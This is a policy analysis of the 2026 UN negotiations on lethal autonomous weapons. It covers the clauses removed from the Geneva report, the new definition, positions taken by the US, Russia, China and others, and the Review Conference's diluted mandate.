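On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he had removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected saying that states "shall" refrain because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore left the matter to any future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal, but Switzerland, South Korea and France were among those who thought the rest of the report could bring agreement.

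The clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the evening of 4 September. A few hours before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the clause did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters a human had already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. This reading answered the sensible part of Israel's objection without changing the text. The meeting then continued in private, and the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. The official date is therefore Friday 4 September, although an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dated the agreement to Saturday.

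The outcome had been in doubt all day. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The Washington Post later reported that the two countries forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's summary of the article, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same article, adds that the changes took about 15 hours. Each of the two countries had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

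The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen. Delegates' statements the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, support much of the Post's account. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects missing from the adopted report, including limits on a weapon's ability to modify its mission parameters, so that clause must have been cut in the final hours. The objections of 1 September are the best evidence of why it was cut, though they don't show which delegation insisted on it.

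The table compares the December draft with what delegates and the press reported about the adopted text.

| Subject | Chair's draft, December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination "operating together" |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
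| Changes a weapon makes to its mission | No significant change without a human | Missing, according to France |
| Deactivation and self-termination | Timely deactivation, a self-termination mechanism, or both | Not on France's list of missing subjects |
| Review of modified weapons | Review if the change significantly affects targeting or expected effects | Missing, according to France |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States refrain, with narrow exceptions | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
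| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed, according to the Post |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Not mentioned | Added during 2026, then removed, according to the Post |

France's silence about deactivation is weak evidence that some version of the clause survived, and it doesn't show whether the American or Chinese wording prevailed.

On 2 September one delegation, quoted in a United Nations transcript, made an honest argument against "predictable" and similar words, which was that they have separate technical meanings. It suggested requiring a weapon to be predictable enough to inform human judgement. That would have been a reasonable compromise, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Removing the requirement altogether is harder to defend. The adopted report does include a requirement, in the chair's summary, that people can understand a weapon's use and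 expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement would be difficult to meet with an unpredictable weapon.

The lack of a rule on modified weapons matters for monitors because a new threshold can change what a weapon attacks. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, but the Geneva report doesn't specify when an update makes a weapon new. The United States said the group had simply needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

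### The new definition

The group had reached provisional agreement on a definition in November 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it began with an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The adopted version, in paragraph 25 of the report, has these elements:

1. There is a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
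2. It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".
3. It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A weapon that monitors itself is still an autonomous weapon under this definition, however often the monitor intervenes, because the monitor is not a human.

The chair put several explanations on record before adoption. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed, so it covers a weapon that can kill even on a mission to destroy an empty radar station. He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. If an officer picks out a particular enemy formation, the people planning the attack have determined the targets. If the officer orders the weapon to attack any tank in a certain area, the weapon determines which tanks to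 strike, and it is not excluded from the definition just because a person chose the category.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the definition a mixed success. He mainly criticizes the words "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" from an earlier draft. The earlier wording suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. That would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new words meant the same and avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways.

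Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may validate it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change between attacks, so it may not be possible to tell in advance what belongs to the weapon system. Because the definition depends on capability, it might even include equipment that is merely capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare by itself.

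Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, and it could be useful for covering monitors. A weapon can usually fire without its monitor, so under the old wording a government might have argued that a monitor on a separate computer was not part of the weapon system. Under the new wording, a monitor that can veto an attack is much more clearly one of the components operating together. However, reviewers may have to examine a very large network to understand one veto.

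### What governments want from the rules

The United States has long argued that autonomy can protect civilians. In 2018 it gave the group a paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, and one of the paper's examples was a munition that destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. The argument is fair in principle, but American scatterable mines have shown that such mechanisms can work less well in war than in tests.

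The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles also call for self-monitoring by requiring its AI to be "governable", meaning that a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and must be possible to disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways. In Geneva, however, the American delegation wanted any duty to neutralise a weapon or intervene in its operation to apply only where feasible. It described only three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The two positions are compatible, because a government can impose a rule on its own forces and still refuse to make it an international standard, though it can also change its own rule whenever it likes.

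American policy on human judgement over the use of force may be about to change. The policy is set out in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to InternetUA, but the government had not published one by late September. The American delegation was therefore negotiating international wording while its own country's rules were under revision.

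Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form, which would let Russia judge whether its own weapons are under human control. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. Russia welcomed the adopted report and wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussion.

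In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by features including the impossibility of termination and the ability to evolve beyond human expectations. Those are extreme forms of the two problems that the December draft addressed. Yet in September 2026 China opposed the limit on changes to mission parameters, objected to specific limits on area and duration, and wanted a more flexible deactivation clause. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a weapon could change its mission without evolving beyond human expectations. But China's proposed prohibition would leave most of the self-monitoring weapons discussed so far unrestricted, since a simple timer is enough to make termination possible.

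At the March session, Belgium's delegate argued for stricter international rules on the practical grounds that commanders want predictable and controllable weapons, because they will be held accountable when something goes wrong, and that developers want guidance for similar reasons. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle the questions that remained open after years of talks. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that also contained non-binding parts. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days a year if it received the same sort of mandate again.

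Other governments wanted to proceed more slowly. India favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 loitering munition is made, accepted the report on the understanding that it was neither a step towards a binding treaty nor a basis for one.

In August 2026 the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press report *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), published in Fortune. The following week the ICRC asked the group to restore a rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which would make a monitor's task much easier. Stop Killer Robots also wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, so no monitor would make those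 weapons acceptable to the campaign.

### The Review Conference

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up the proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The more important dispute was over what the expert group should do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the proposed wording changed during the week. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the article gives specific changes to the wording.

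| When | Proposed task for the group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main parts in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
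| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to agree to any negotiations. Russia also argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. The group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

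A clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Because that figure includes states that had only kept the option open, it isn't directly comparable with the earlier count of more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the chair's text. It does show how isolated the opponents of a binding instrument were, but their isolation made no difference because decisions required consensus.

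The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". That claim has some merit, because the 2023 mandate covered only *elements* of an instrument, whereas the new one covers the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Their disappointment seems justified, because the United States and Russia can each block the text in 2028, or accept it and still block its legal force. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, a deadline governments have now missed.

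States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A majority could then agree on strict rules for self-modifying weapons without American or Russian consent, but neither country would be bound by a treaty it didn't join. The United States has already missed one related meeting, the UN's informal exchange on military AI in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums.

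The group may return to the rules on self-regulation when it resumes. France wants experts to discuss limits on changes to mission parameters, and the United States wants more work on when states should review modified weapons. A clause could let a weapon tighten its own limits but require a human to loosen them. This would partly address the objection that the December wording was too restrictive. It would still need support from governments that want to authorise some looser limits in advance and from those that want a person to approve each one when it takes effect.
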